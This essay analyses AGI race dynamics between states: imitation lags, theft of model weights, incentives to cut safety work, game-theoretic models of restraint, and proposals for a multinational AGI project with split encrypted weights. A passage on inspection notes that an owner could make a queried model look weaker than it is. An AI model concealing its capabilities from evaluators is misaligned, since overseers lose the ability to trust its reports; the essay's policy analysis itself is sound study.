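Kokotajlo thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he puts the chance at between 5% and 50% that superintelligent systems could design and build something like self-replicating nanomachines in under three months. Davidson accepts the 5% figure. He is more doubtful about ordinary industry, where the leader would need help from existing companies. ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines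 that print advanced chips, could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the laggard. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers.

Nobody has evidence about how fast an AGI could build factories. But a lead of a few months is enough for a state to outgrow the rest of the world only if factories multiply several times faster than Davidson first expected.

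### Which weapons could be ready in time?

Kokotajlo argues in the same exchange that when everything moves 100 times faster, a six-month lead is worth about 50 years of ordinary military progress. That could let a small country beat a large one.

But his historical comparisons are between whole armed forces, and the stronger side had spent decades building its ships and aircraft. If research goes 100 times faster but shipbuilding doesn't speed up, six months gives a leader 50 years' worth of designs but only six months' worth of ships. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. They add that progress in robotics has been slow by comparison, which could hold up production.

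Some weapons require much less manufacturing than others. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* mentions drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyberweapons as possible routes to military dominance. The leader would need factories to build a drone swarm, but it could copy and use a cyberweapon as soon as its AI had written the software.

The leader might use such a weapon on its rival's AI program. That would give it more time for slower kinds of conversion, though it would not conquer anyone. If the attack raised the average lag from four months to eight, the chance of being alone for six months would rise from 22% to 47%. Davidson mentions sabotage and buying up most of the world's AI chips as ways for a company to protect its lead in AI.

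A short lead is least likely to be enough against a rival with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead in superintelligence could defeat those weapons, while Fearon thinks even a very advanced AGI could not do so reliably. Fearon's view is more plausible if the lead lasts only a few months, because in that time the leader would have to find nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile missiles and build the means to destroy them. Even with the better sensors that Aschenbrenner expects, a mistake about a single submarine could let the rival destroy several of the leader's cities.

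A lead of a few months might therefore be enough to cripple a rival's networks or get years ahead in technology, but probably not to make a nuclear-armed rival harmless. A state that wanted only the cyber or technological advantage might still think it worth leaving to build AGI alone.

### Would the rival wait?

Forethought's essay leaves out military responses. Kokotajlo says that a small country could outgrow the world only if nobody attacked it, though he is less sure that an embargo would stop it. Assuming that nobody would attack is a large assumption, because a government that believes a rival will permanently dominate it in four months has little reason to wait.

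Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state in that position to consider sabotage or a missile strike, either of which could halt work at a data centre almost immediately. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

An attack that destroyed the leader's chips would leave its methods intact and might only delay it, but even a delay is a serious problem for a plan that has to be complete within months. Suppose an attack delayed the leader by three months, from six to nine, and left the rival's program untouched. With a four-month average lag, the leader's chance of finishing in time would fall from 22% to 11%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, however, that a well-funded program could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker got in.

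Secrecy would help the leader avoid this, but factories are much harder to hide than software. So the quickest and least visible ways to gain a lasting advantage would also leave most of a rival's physical strength intact.

### What if the rival steals the accelerator?

If a state pulls ahead because its AI does the research, a rival that steals the file of model weights can use the same AI to speed up its own research. The lead might then not widen at all.

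Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's first AGI takes four months to build a successor, and that each new model works twice as fast as the last. The second generation is ready after four months, the third after six, the fourth after seven and the fifth after seven and a half. A thief with as many chips as the leader stays level if it steals the first model on the day it is finished and runs it at once.

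If the thief needs two months to get the stolen model running, it reaches each generation two months after the leader. At seven and a half months, the leader has its fifth generation and the thief only its second. The lag is still two months, but the difference in ability has become very large. If progress then stops because the methods have reached their limit, the thief has its own fifth generation two months later and the gap closes. The leader's advantage is permanent only if the leader can use its more capable models to secure it before then.

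Davidson makes the same point about a laggard that steals nothing. He accepts that a six-month lead during a very fast takeoff might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But once software progress slows, the laggard gets AI that is about as good, and it may have time to catch up if building the factories takes several more years. Kokotajlo expects the factories to start multiplying before software progress slows, so he thinks the laggard would be too late.

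The thief is much worse off if it is short of chips. With a fifth of the leader's compute, it would finish its first successor more than a year after the leader had finished all five generations. A shortage of compute can hurt the leader too. Kokotajlo imagines Israel, with 5% of the world's compute, reaching superintelligence six months before the United States, but concedes that the Americans, with more than ten times as much compute, would catch up quite fast.

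The leader can also try to keep its later models from being stolen. Kokotajlo thinks this would become easier during a takeoff, because AI systems would replace employees whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit, and a more advanced AI would be better at defending its own network. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspects that companies give away more information by selling and describing their products than they lose to spies and hackers. A secret state program would not sell or describe its products.

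Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so these defences would have to be ready before the acceleration began. A state that waited until it had AGI to start on them would be most exposed to theft in the first few months, when a stolen model would help the thief most.

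## Does an insecure lead calm the race or speed it up?

A leader in an accelerating race has good reason to guard its model, but better security doesn't necessarily make the race safer. Some researchers think protecting model weights gives states more reason to race, while others think a leader that expects theft has to rush. Both are probably right, but about different stages of a race.

### Why might leaks calm a race?

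If a state's weights are secure, it stays the only one with AGI for longer after winning the race. This makes winning worth more to that state and losing worse for its rival, so both have more reason to try to win. This is only one side effect of security, so one can accept the argument and still think that developers should guard their weights.

Fear of losing can start a race as easily as ambition, and a lead that doesn't last gives states less to fear. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, a state whose rival gets AGI first loses about 130 if it takes 48 months on average to catch up, but about 15 if it takes four. Suppose a member of a joint project suspects that a partner is about to leave. It has much less reason to leave first if being left behind means losing 15 rather than 130.

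The LessWrong post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* uses similar reasoning to consider what would happen if AI companies had to give competitors access to the models they use internally. Each company could use its competitors' best coding models, so it would spend less on building its own and more on other things that set it apart. Progress at the frontier would slow without anyone ordering it. But a state never knows whether its next attempt at theft will work, so it can't rely on theft the way a company could rely on guaranteed access. A government that fears for its survival will probably keep its own program going.

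Spying can also calm a race by showing each side where the other stands. Suppose two states are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance the other is well ahead. If falling well behind would be a disaster, each will speed up to be safe, then speed up again when it sees the other doing the same. A reliable report that the two are level could stop this. Nuclear inspections work in a similar way, since a state that knows how many warheads its rival has needn't build for the worst case.

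The comparison with warheads is imperfect. A spy who steals a model to find out how good it is also gets the model, whereas an inspector who counts warheads gets only information. Extra warheads also add little once a country has several thousand, but an AI that can do research helps its owner build a better one. After a theft, each state might therefore worry that the other was already using the model to get ahead. A state that learned from spying that it was far behind might give up, but it might also panic.

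### Why might leaks speed it up?

A leader that expects theft has less time to be careful. A hypothetical example from an online debate about weight security illustrates this with numbers.

The leader has an AI that automates 90% of AI research. The leader is two steps away from superintelligence, and each should take four months at full speed. If the leader were sure of this, it could relax, because it would reach superintelligence in eight months, while a thief with a fifth as much compute would need 40.

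But the leader doesn't know exactly how hard the steps are, and it knows even less about how quickly its rival works. It thinks a rival that has stolen the AI might arrive in as little as five months or might take 80, so a cautious leader must plan for five. If the rival has to build an equivalent AI first, that would take at least 12 more months, and the leader can plan for 17. It could use the extra year to put more than half its compute into safety work and to negotiate with the rival over inspections and sharing the benefits.

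The five-month figure is too low on the example's own assumptions, because it is the shortest estimate for one step and the rival has to take two. With both steps, the leader has at least ten months if the rival steals the AI and 22 if it doesn't. This makes the example less alarming, because a leader that needed the expected eight months would still finish first, with two months to spare after a theft and 14 without one. In both versions, the theft saves the rival 12 months, the time it would need to build the AI itself.

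Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader two years ahead could stop for six months and still be ahead depends on the same kind of slack. It implies that a state could reduce racing later by going faster now, if that gave it a bigger lead. But a government that set up its program to beat a rival may find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it is. A growing lead may also prompt the rival to speed up and put more effort into stealing.

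Theft can draw laggards into the race too. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a lagging country could overtake the leader much more easily if it stole an unreleased model that made AI research five times as fast. Banerjee thinks stealing a model without this ability may be less valuable. A thief with few chips would still lose ground to the owner, for the reasons given earlier, so the prospect of theft should most tempt laggards with plenty of chips.

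### What if security comes after the first theft?

Leaks discourage a leader only if it expects them to continue. Suppose a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast. It builds the model mainly because customers will pay for it, so the risk of theft doesn't deter it. A rival state steals the model immediately, and the company's government responds by securing the laboratory. The rival now also works ten times as fast, but it won't be able to steal the next model, so the government races to build that model before the rival can build its own.

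Here the leak does not calm the race, because it comes too late to discourage the company from building the first model and stops just as the government starts work on the next one. The theft in *AI 2027* leads to a similar sequence.

If the laboratory had been secure from the start, its government would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations. Poor security could slow the race if the government had to pause to fix it, but the government might not pause at all. Even if it did, the pause would probably be more useful later, when the leader had an AI that could help with safety research.

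How plausible this sequence is depends on how quickly a government can secure a laboratory. The strongest defences take years to prepare, so a government that began after the first theft might keep losing models for some time, in which case neither side could expect to have an exclusive model soon. The dangerous case is one where a government has prepared its defences in advance but hasn't yet put them into use.

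### At what lag does it pay to cut corners?

The speed of the leak also matters. Suppose that a state needs six months alone with AGI to secure a permanent advantage, but could do it in three by skipping safety work. The chance of finishing before the rival catches up follows from the formula for conversion time given earlier:

| Average imitation lag | Careful, 6 months | Hurried, 3 months | Gain from hurrying |
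|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 5% | 5 points |
| 4 months | 22% | 47% | 25 points |
| 7 months | 42% | 65% | 23 points |
| 48 months | 88% | 94% | 6 points |

With these numbers, the state gains most from hurrying when the lag is just over four months. It gains little at a lag of 48 months, because it will probably succeed anyway, or at one month, because it will probably fail anyway.

That is close to the lags testers now measure between companies, but the match is partly coincidence, because the lag at which hurrying helps most depends on how long conversion takes. If a careful conversion took two years and a hurried one took one year, that lag would be about 17 months.

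This partly reconciles the two views. People who expect leaks to calm the race tend to imagine a rival that catches up almost at once, while people who expect leaks to speed it up tend to imagine one a few months behind. In the table, security that lengthened the lag from one month to four would give the leader more reason to cut corners, but security that lengthened it from seven months to 48 would give the leader less.

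### When would two developers hold back?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a fuller model of the choice between racing and restraint. They ask when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government making them. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, each developer chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a developer's top speed. There is no danger while the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both developers risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The risk depends on how far the leader exceeds the threshold, not on the follower's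 capability.

A developer's profit rises at a rate α when it advances at full speed, and falls at a rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk of disaster with one number, λ, which is the constant risk that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, possibly rising, risk. They find three cases:

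- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the developers race. Permanent restraint can't last, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable. Each developer does what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader gains by staying at the safety threshold for a while.

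The term 1 − g is how much faster a developer can go than is safe. If both developers race, their profits grow faster than if both hold back, by (1 − g)(α − β). They prefer to race when the risk is smaller than this extra growth. A developer that holds back alone gives up more, because its rival doesn't slow down too, so it takes a higher risk to make one developer slow down alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 30% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as the developers can. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, the developers race when the risk is below 5% a year. Between 5% and 15%, either racing or restraint is possible, and above 15%, only restraint is stable.

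In the middle range, developers can end up in a race that neither wants. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races, although both would be better off if both held back. Faster progress on safety, a higher risk of disaster and more patient developers make restraint more likely.

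In this model, developers can show restraint even when one is ahead. If the leader isn't too far above the safety threshold, it can pause while its rival races to catch up, and then both can advance only as fast as safety improves. But if safety is far behind, waiting for it would bring a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader may keep racing.

### Is seeing an advance the same as having it?

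Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each developer can see what the other is doing, and suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed period before its developer releases it. A developer that secretly abandons restraint can advance at full speed during that period, while its rival still advances only as fast as safety does. Once the rival notices and starts racing, both move at top speed, so the rival can't close the gap.

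The longer this delay, the bigger the secret lead, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. With the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, their formula gives these limits:

| Risk of disaster above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% a year | 12 months |
| 10% a year | Nearly 6 years |
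| 15% a year or more | Any delay |

The delay in this table is the time before a rival sees an advance, while the imitation lag is the time before the rival has it too. Theft shortens both, but inspection shortens only the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh don't include copying in their model, so the secret lead never goes away. As an illustration, suppose instead that the rival copies the advance once, when it discovers it, and both developers then race from the same level. With a risk of 6% a year, secretly racing would be worthwhile only if the delay were longer than about four years and eight months, compared with one year when the rival can't copy. Quick imitation therefore makes a secret breach less advantageous, as those who expect leaks to calm the race would predict.

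Letting a rival see an advance sooner helps restraint without giving the rival a model that speeds up its research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could let outside evaluators, such as METR, track their models before release. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a LessWrong post, similarly combines openness with security. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments could each see how the other was using its compute, and both countries' weights would be secure against theft by a state. According to the post, a leak wouldn't necessarily be fatal, but it would greatly speed up secret projects.

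Letting a rival query a model is a less reliable way for the owner to show how advanced its AI is. The rival would have to be sure that it was using the owner's best model and that the owner hadn't made the model look weaker than it was.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study developers that can stop for good but learn that a rival has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, both may race forever, because a developer that stops can't expect its rival to respond in time. If news travels faster, each may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop. When the developers trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore first destroy an outcome in which both stop at once, and further improvement then restores it.

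Inspections can also reveal more than an inspected state wants to show. Katzke and Futerman describe research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem is why arms control agreements are rare. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes less secure. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is smaller for superintelligence, because it would require enormous data centres that rivals could see from outside. They acknowledge that control would be harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less compute. Seeing a data centre from outside also doesn't show what its chips are doing.

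Even with good monitoring, a state needs time to respond to a breach. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a lead provides some of that time, because a follower that breaks an agreement must first close the gap. A follower that copies little from the leader closes it sooner. This suggests that a leader can more safely hold back when its rival mostly copies, since holding back leaves the rival less to copy. But in most versions of the model, the time to respond shrinks over the life of the agreement, so a lead that protects the leader at first may not do so two years later.

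### How much trust does restraint take?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is mainly a problem of trust. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their description of the game implies that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone, though their printed table appears to swap these two figures. With the payoffs as described, a state prefers to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

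The threshold is low because the reward for racing alone is small. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Quick imitation reduces the reward, so it should also reduce how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. This is another way leaks could calm a race that hasn't started.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might still race if its rival seemed dangerous enough. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will therefore build, because it sees that as the smaller risk.

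But the 20% might depend on what the United States does. If China were relying on copying American work, an American pause might reduce its chance of success to, say, 5%, and holding back would then be the safer choice. If China could succeed by itself, the pause would make little difference.

Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. According to *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Such statements are easy to make when nobody expects a pause, and they don't show how governments would behave if they thought their survival was at stake.

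### What does this mean for leaving a joint project?

A member considering leaving a joint project hasn't yet started racing alone, so leaks affect its choice most directly by shrinking the prize for building AGI alone. Leaks also make it less dangerous to be left behind, so they weaken both the ambition to leave and the fear that another member will leave first.

A government that thinks ahead should allow for the loss of slack, even though it comes later. If it left, it would have to choose between being careful and staying ahead. In the earlier example of a strong state with a four-month lag and a six-month conversion time, leaving was worth about 412 and staying 380. If hurrying added a 7% risk of losing all the benefits of AGI, the two options would be about equally good.

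This argues for staying only if the government takes the risk seriously. A government that didn't might leave because it expected to secure its advantage quickly, then cut corners to finish before its rival caught up. In that case, leaks would not have kept it in the project and would have made its race more dangerous.

Leaks can make a breakup less likely but more harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project with secure technology has a 30% chance of breaking up, and that the race that follows has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The overall risk of disaster from a breakup is then 3%. If leaks cut the chance of a breakup to 20% but raised the race's chance of disaster to 20%, the overall risk would be 4%. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which would be larger.

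If a state has already broken away to build AGI alone, letting rivals steal from it reduces the danger only if they catch up so fast that it stops trying to stay ahead. It would do better to protect its weights and let inspectors see enough of its work to reassure its rivals, as long as it used the extra time to slow down.

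## Do leaks weaken the joint project too?

A joint project can leak too. Outsiders might steal or distil its model, and a member might leave and copy what the others go on to build. Economists have studied similar problems among companies that share research and countries that share the cost of protecting the climate. They treat leaks as a reason for companies to cooperate but as a reason for countries to stay out of climate treaties.

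### Why leaks can favour joining

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two companies that sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers a company's own production costs, and a fraction β of the benefit reaches its rival free. If β is 0.8, research that cuts one company's unit cost by 10 cuts the other's by 8.

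Once both have chosen their research, x₁ and x₂, the first company produces

**q₁ = [m + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b**

where m and b are positive numbers that describe the market. The term 2β − 1 gives the effect of the rival's research on the first company. That research lowers the first company's costs through the leak, but it also makes the rival a tougher competitor. The two effects cancel when β is 0.5. Above that, each company gains from the other's research, and below it, each loses.

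Two companies that set their research budgets together to maximise their combined profit consider how each one's research affects the other, which a company acting alone ignores. They do more research than they would separately if β is above 0.5, and less if it is below. With one set of invented market conditions, they do 78% more when β is 0.8 and 40% less when it is 0.2. The companies can't lose by cooperating, since they could always agree on the budgets they would have chosen separately.

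If the same is true of states, two states that would copy most of each other's AI research anyway should pool it. Otherwise, each will spend less on research and hope that the other pays for it. When little of the research leaks, states that work separately do more of it than they would together, partly to get ahead of each other, which looks more like a race.

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin call their own analysis "very partial", and faster research isn't clearly a benefit if AGI is dangerous. A bigger limitation here is that the model has only two companies. When they cooperate, nobody is left outside to copy them, and neither company considers leaving to live off the other's work.

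### Why leaks can also favour staying out

Economists who study climate treaties ask which countries would join and which would leave. A country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it cuts its own emissions, so each would prefer to leave the cuts to others. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In their survey of the research, stable coalitions are usually small.

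One remedy is to link the climate treaty to a benefit that its members can keep to themselves. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (1995), the same two economists link it to joint research, so that a country that leaves the treaty also loses the shared technology. They add in their 1997 survey that this works provided that little of the new technology leaks to countries that haven't signed, because a country that can get the technology anyway loses nothing by staying out.

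Carraro and Siniscalco's research model assumes that outsiders get none of the benefit. *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2013) lets some of it leak to them. In this model, members share all their research with one another and decide together how much to spend. At most six countries remain in the agreement, however many there are in the world, and the number falls to three as more leaks out. All countries will stay in a looser agreement that only requires them to share information, but it achieves little because each still decides its own spending. El-Sayed and Rubio also report that studies of how research agreements would work in practice disagree about whether such agreements attract more members.

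The figures of six and three depend on the model's assumptions about the costs of pollution and research, so they don't predict the size of an AGI project. Free-riding is also less attractive with AGI than with emission cuts. An outsider benefits from other countries' cuts even if it gets none of their technology, but an outsider that can't copy an AGI might get little and could be in danger from those who have it.

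The results for companies and for climate treaties are compatible because they concern leaks to different parties. Leaks between partners make it wasteful for them to work separately, while outsiders who benefit from leaks have less need to join. The members of a joint project would therefore want to share research freely with each other but keep it from outsiders, which is hard because every researcher who learns a method can also pass it on.

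Members may also prefer to keep other countries out. Carraro and Siniscalco describe a case in which joint research gives members a competitive advantage that shrinks as more countries share it, so members do best by refusing some countries that want to join. An AGI project might do the same to protect its secrets and lead, but the countries it refused would have more reason to steal.

### What is it worth to leave and copy?

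In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, staying is worth 380, after the member has paid 20 towards the costs. Suppose that the member instead leaves, builds nothing, and copies the project's AGI at a cost of k. It has no AGI until the copying succeeds, so

**value of copying = s/r − (s − l)/(r + h) − k**

This is the earlier formula for leaving, applied to a state that is certain to lose the race and pays k instead of the cost of its own program. The table compares copying with the other choices open to a strong state:

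| Average imitation lag | Race alone, with a 70% chance of winning | Leave and copy | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 437 | 270 − k | 380 |
| 12 months | 372 | 357 − k | 380 |
| 7 months | 360 | 374 − k | 380 |
| 4 months | 352 | 385 − k | 380 |
| 1 month | 343 | 396 − k | 380 |

With a 48-month lag, the state should race. With a four-month lag, it shouldn't race, but it should leave the joint project and copy if that costs less than about 5. Leaks thus tempt the state to free-ride instead of race. At lags between about five and 15 months, staying is the best choice even if copying is free. Most of the lags that testers now measure between companies fall in or near that range, but the range would shift with different invented numbers.

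At a four-month lag, the member gains little by copying. It saves 20 in contributions but loses about 15 by waiting, so it comes out ahead only if k is below 5. It may also have to keep paying as the project improves its model. Paying 0.05 a month for ever is worth 5 today, which would cancel the gain. That payment is just over 1% of the 4 a month that shared AGI is worth.

Even a small gain from leaving could break up a project if the remaining members had to pay more each time one left. Suppose that five members split a cost of 100 and each could copy for 2. The first to leave gains about 3. The other four then pay 25 each, so the next to leave gains about 8. This could continue until one member was paying the whole 100, which that member would still prefer to having no AGI. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, in which somebody has to pay and everyone hopes it will be somebody else.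 Carraro and Siniscalco describe climate treaties the same way, with some countries signing and others free-riding.

### What if outsiders copy the project?

The figure of 380 excludes any extra benefit to members from being ahead of outsiders. If each member instead gets an extra 1 a month until an outsider has AGI too, staying is worth about 412 with a 48-month lag and 384 with a four-month lag. Leaks do therefore make the joint project less valuable, but they reduce the value of racing alone much more, from 437 to 352.

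A state that races alone has more to lose from leaks, because it hopes to keep the whole lead, while a member of the joint project gets only a share. In the model, shorter lags make racing less attractive compared with staying in the project, as long as a member's share of the project's lead is worth less than 3 a month to the strong state. If the share is worth more than that, the state should prefer staying at any lag. So outsiders' ability to copy the joint project is not a reason to race alone.

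A share of the lead also makes free-riding less attractive, because a member that leaves loses that share. If members get an extra 1 a month and copiers lag by four months, copying is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1.

### What do members get that a copier can't?

The model suggests that a project could keep its members by offering them modest benefits that nobody can copy. One is early access, since members get each new AI model the day it is ready. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists several others in its case for a joint program of "AI bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some computing power, but not enough to compete individually with the United States or China.

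Countries could enter a joint project at different levels, from founding member to research partner. Members would have guaranteed, cheap access to the models, a say in how the program is run, and regular reports of its research findings. A country that copied models would have none of these guarantees. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the owner of a closed model can restrict or end access at any time. Open-weight models can also come with conditions. The licence for Meta's Llama models, for example, rules out most military uses. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from releasing the weights of the most advanced models as these become more dangerous.

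They also argue that following closely behind is more expensive than it looks. The leading states earn money from their AI and spend it on the next model, while followers must keep subsidising their own efforts and run their economies on weaker systems. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, though it warns that such figures are unreliable. A country that left the joint project to copy one model might save money at first but then be unable to afford to build the next.

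The blueprint is advocacy, and these arguments are about copying American or Chinese models, not a joint project's. They apply to a country that would rely on its rivals' goodwill. A state with good spies and enough chips could run a stolen AGI without a licence or anyone's permission. Such a state would find it hardest to copy the benefits that depend on the other members' continued cooperation, such as chip supplies and technical support.

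A vote in the joint project matters less to a state that has its own copy of the AGI, because the state can retrain that copy as it likes without a vote. It would still need a vote to influence how everyone else's AGI behaved.

### How Forethought's plan deals with leaks

Forethought models its proposed US-led project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

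Members would give the project a short monopoly by agreeing not to train frontier models outside it for use in AI research. The project could then pause for a few months at a time, which Forethought thinks could be hugely valuable. The monopoly should also make the weights easier to secure, although adding members makes security harder.

The plan's most distinctive protection, if it proves technically feasible, is to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spy has an independent 30% chance of success against each founder. If every founder held a complete copy, the spy would have a 96% chance of getting at least one. If the spy needed parts from six founders, the chance would be less than 3%.

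Splitting the weights would protect them in storage, but not in use. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, so data centres in several countries would need guarding. Splitting the weights would also not protect the methods used to train them.

The split is mainly meant to stop the United States from taking the AGI for itself once the project has built it. The founders' leaders would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. But one or more companies would do the development (the plan's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). If the United States left, it would probably keep many of the people who knew how to build the model, along with half the project's chips. The protections would stop it from taking the model with it, but perhaps not from building another.

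Even weak states could use the threat of leaking AGI to get a place in the joint project, or better terms once inside. Forethought suggests that democracies with a rival program might threaten to sell its weights to China.

### Paying outsiders not to steal

The plan also gives non-members something to lose. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not tried to train models above a set size without permission and had not attacked members, including by hacking. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, part of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan reserves 10% of the project's shares for these countries, half divided equally and half by population. Other non-members would be shut out of AI-related trade.

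These benefits reduce what a thief would gain. In the illustrative model, if restricted access is worth 2.5 a month, a country that steals a copy gains 1.5 a month instead of 4. But generous terms also reduce the reason to join. A member's 380 equals 3.8 a month for ever, so if non-members got more than that for free, nobody would have a financial reason to join. Members would still have votes, profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy advanced chips.

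Access to the models also lets a non-member distil them by training a smaller model on their answers. The test of good standing might not detect this, because the smaller model could stay below the size limit. A country that ran stolen weights would not need to train anything, so the project would have to detect the theft.

The threat to cut off trade may also be hard to carry out. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* notes that trade sanctions against free-riders are an old idea in the climate literature. Carraro and Siniscalco warn that some countries would lose by imposing them, which makes the threat less convincing. A project that refused to sell AI to a large economy would likewise lose a large customer.

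### Would it be better to share knowledge?

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes another way to encourage restraint. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons get this help in return for promising not to build any. Stafford and Trager consider a similar deal for AI, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard gives up the most dangerous research.

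In their model, each side decides in every period whether to do research, which sometimes leads to a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take to reach an AI powerful enough to end the race. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both may go back to racing.

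The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would have reason to refuse instalments, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to be caught. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and carry on racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

The deal sometimes works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing. Both keep the deal when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

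This is a problem for Forethought's offer to non-members, which is mainly access and money. Countries that accepted it would stop training frontier models and fall behind, and the project might then have little reason to keep its promises. Sharing methods would be a better guarantee, but it would also help a country that later decided to build its own AGI. The nuclear treaty has the same weakness, since critics think civilian help has spread weapons technology. Stafford and Trager still consider the treaty a success, because about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have.

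Their model leaves out theft. If a laggard could steal the leader's discoveries, it would have less reason to give anything up for them. But theft might also keep the laggard close enough to be worth bargaining with when the gap would otherwise be too large for a deal.

### Britain as a former partner

The country best placed to copy a joint project may be a former member. Its researchers know the methods, and it may have some of the data centres. Good security against outsiders would do little to deter it. If outsiders needed 48 months to copy the project but a former member needed only four, leaving to copy it would still be worth 385 − k to that member.

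Britain was in this position after the Second World War. British scientists had concluded by July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and many of them joined the American project after an agreement in August 1943. Nineteen were at Los Alamos, according to Fakley's *The British Mission*. They worked in groups across the laboratory, and six headed joint groups, but the Americans kept them out of the work on plutonium's preparation, chemistry and metallurgy.

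In 1946 the US Congress ended the partnership by passing the Atomic Energy Act. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it on 3 October 1952. William Penney, who had led one of the joint groups at Los Alamos, directed the design. Fakley, an official at the British defence ministry, writes that there is "no dispute" that Britain benefited considerably from taking part. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways.

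Even with inside knowledge, Britain was slow to build a bomb. Its first test came more than seven years after the first American one and three years after the Soviet one. The program took five years and nine months from the decision to the test, and the first of its two large plutonium reactors didn't start operating until October 1950. As in the Soviet Union, making the material probably took longer than working out the design. Britain also spent far less than Stalin did.

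Britain didn't choose to leave, so its case is little evidence of whether a member would leave to free-ride. It is better evidence of what a partner does when the leader shuts it out. The United States ended cooperation, but Britain built an atomic bomb anyway. After Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States shared secrets with it again.

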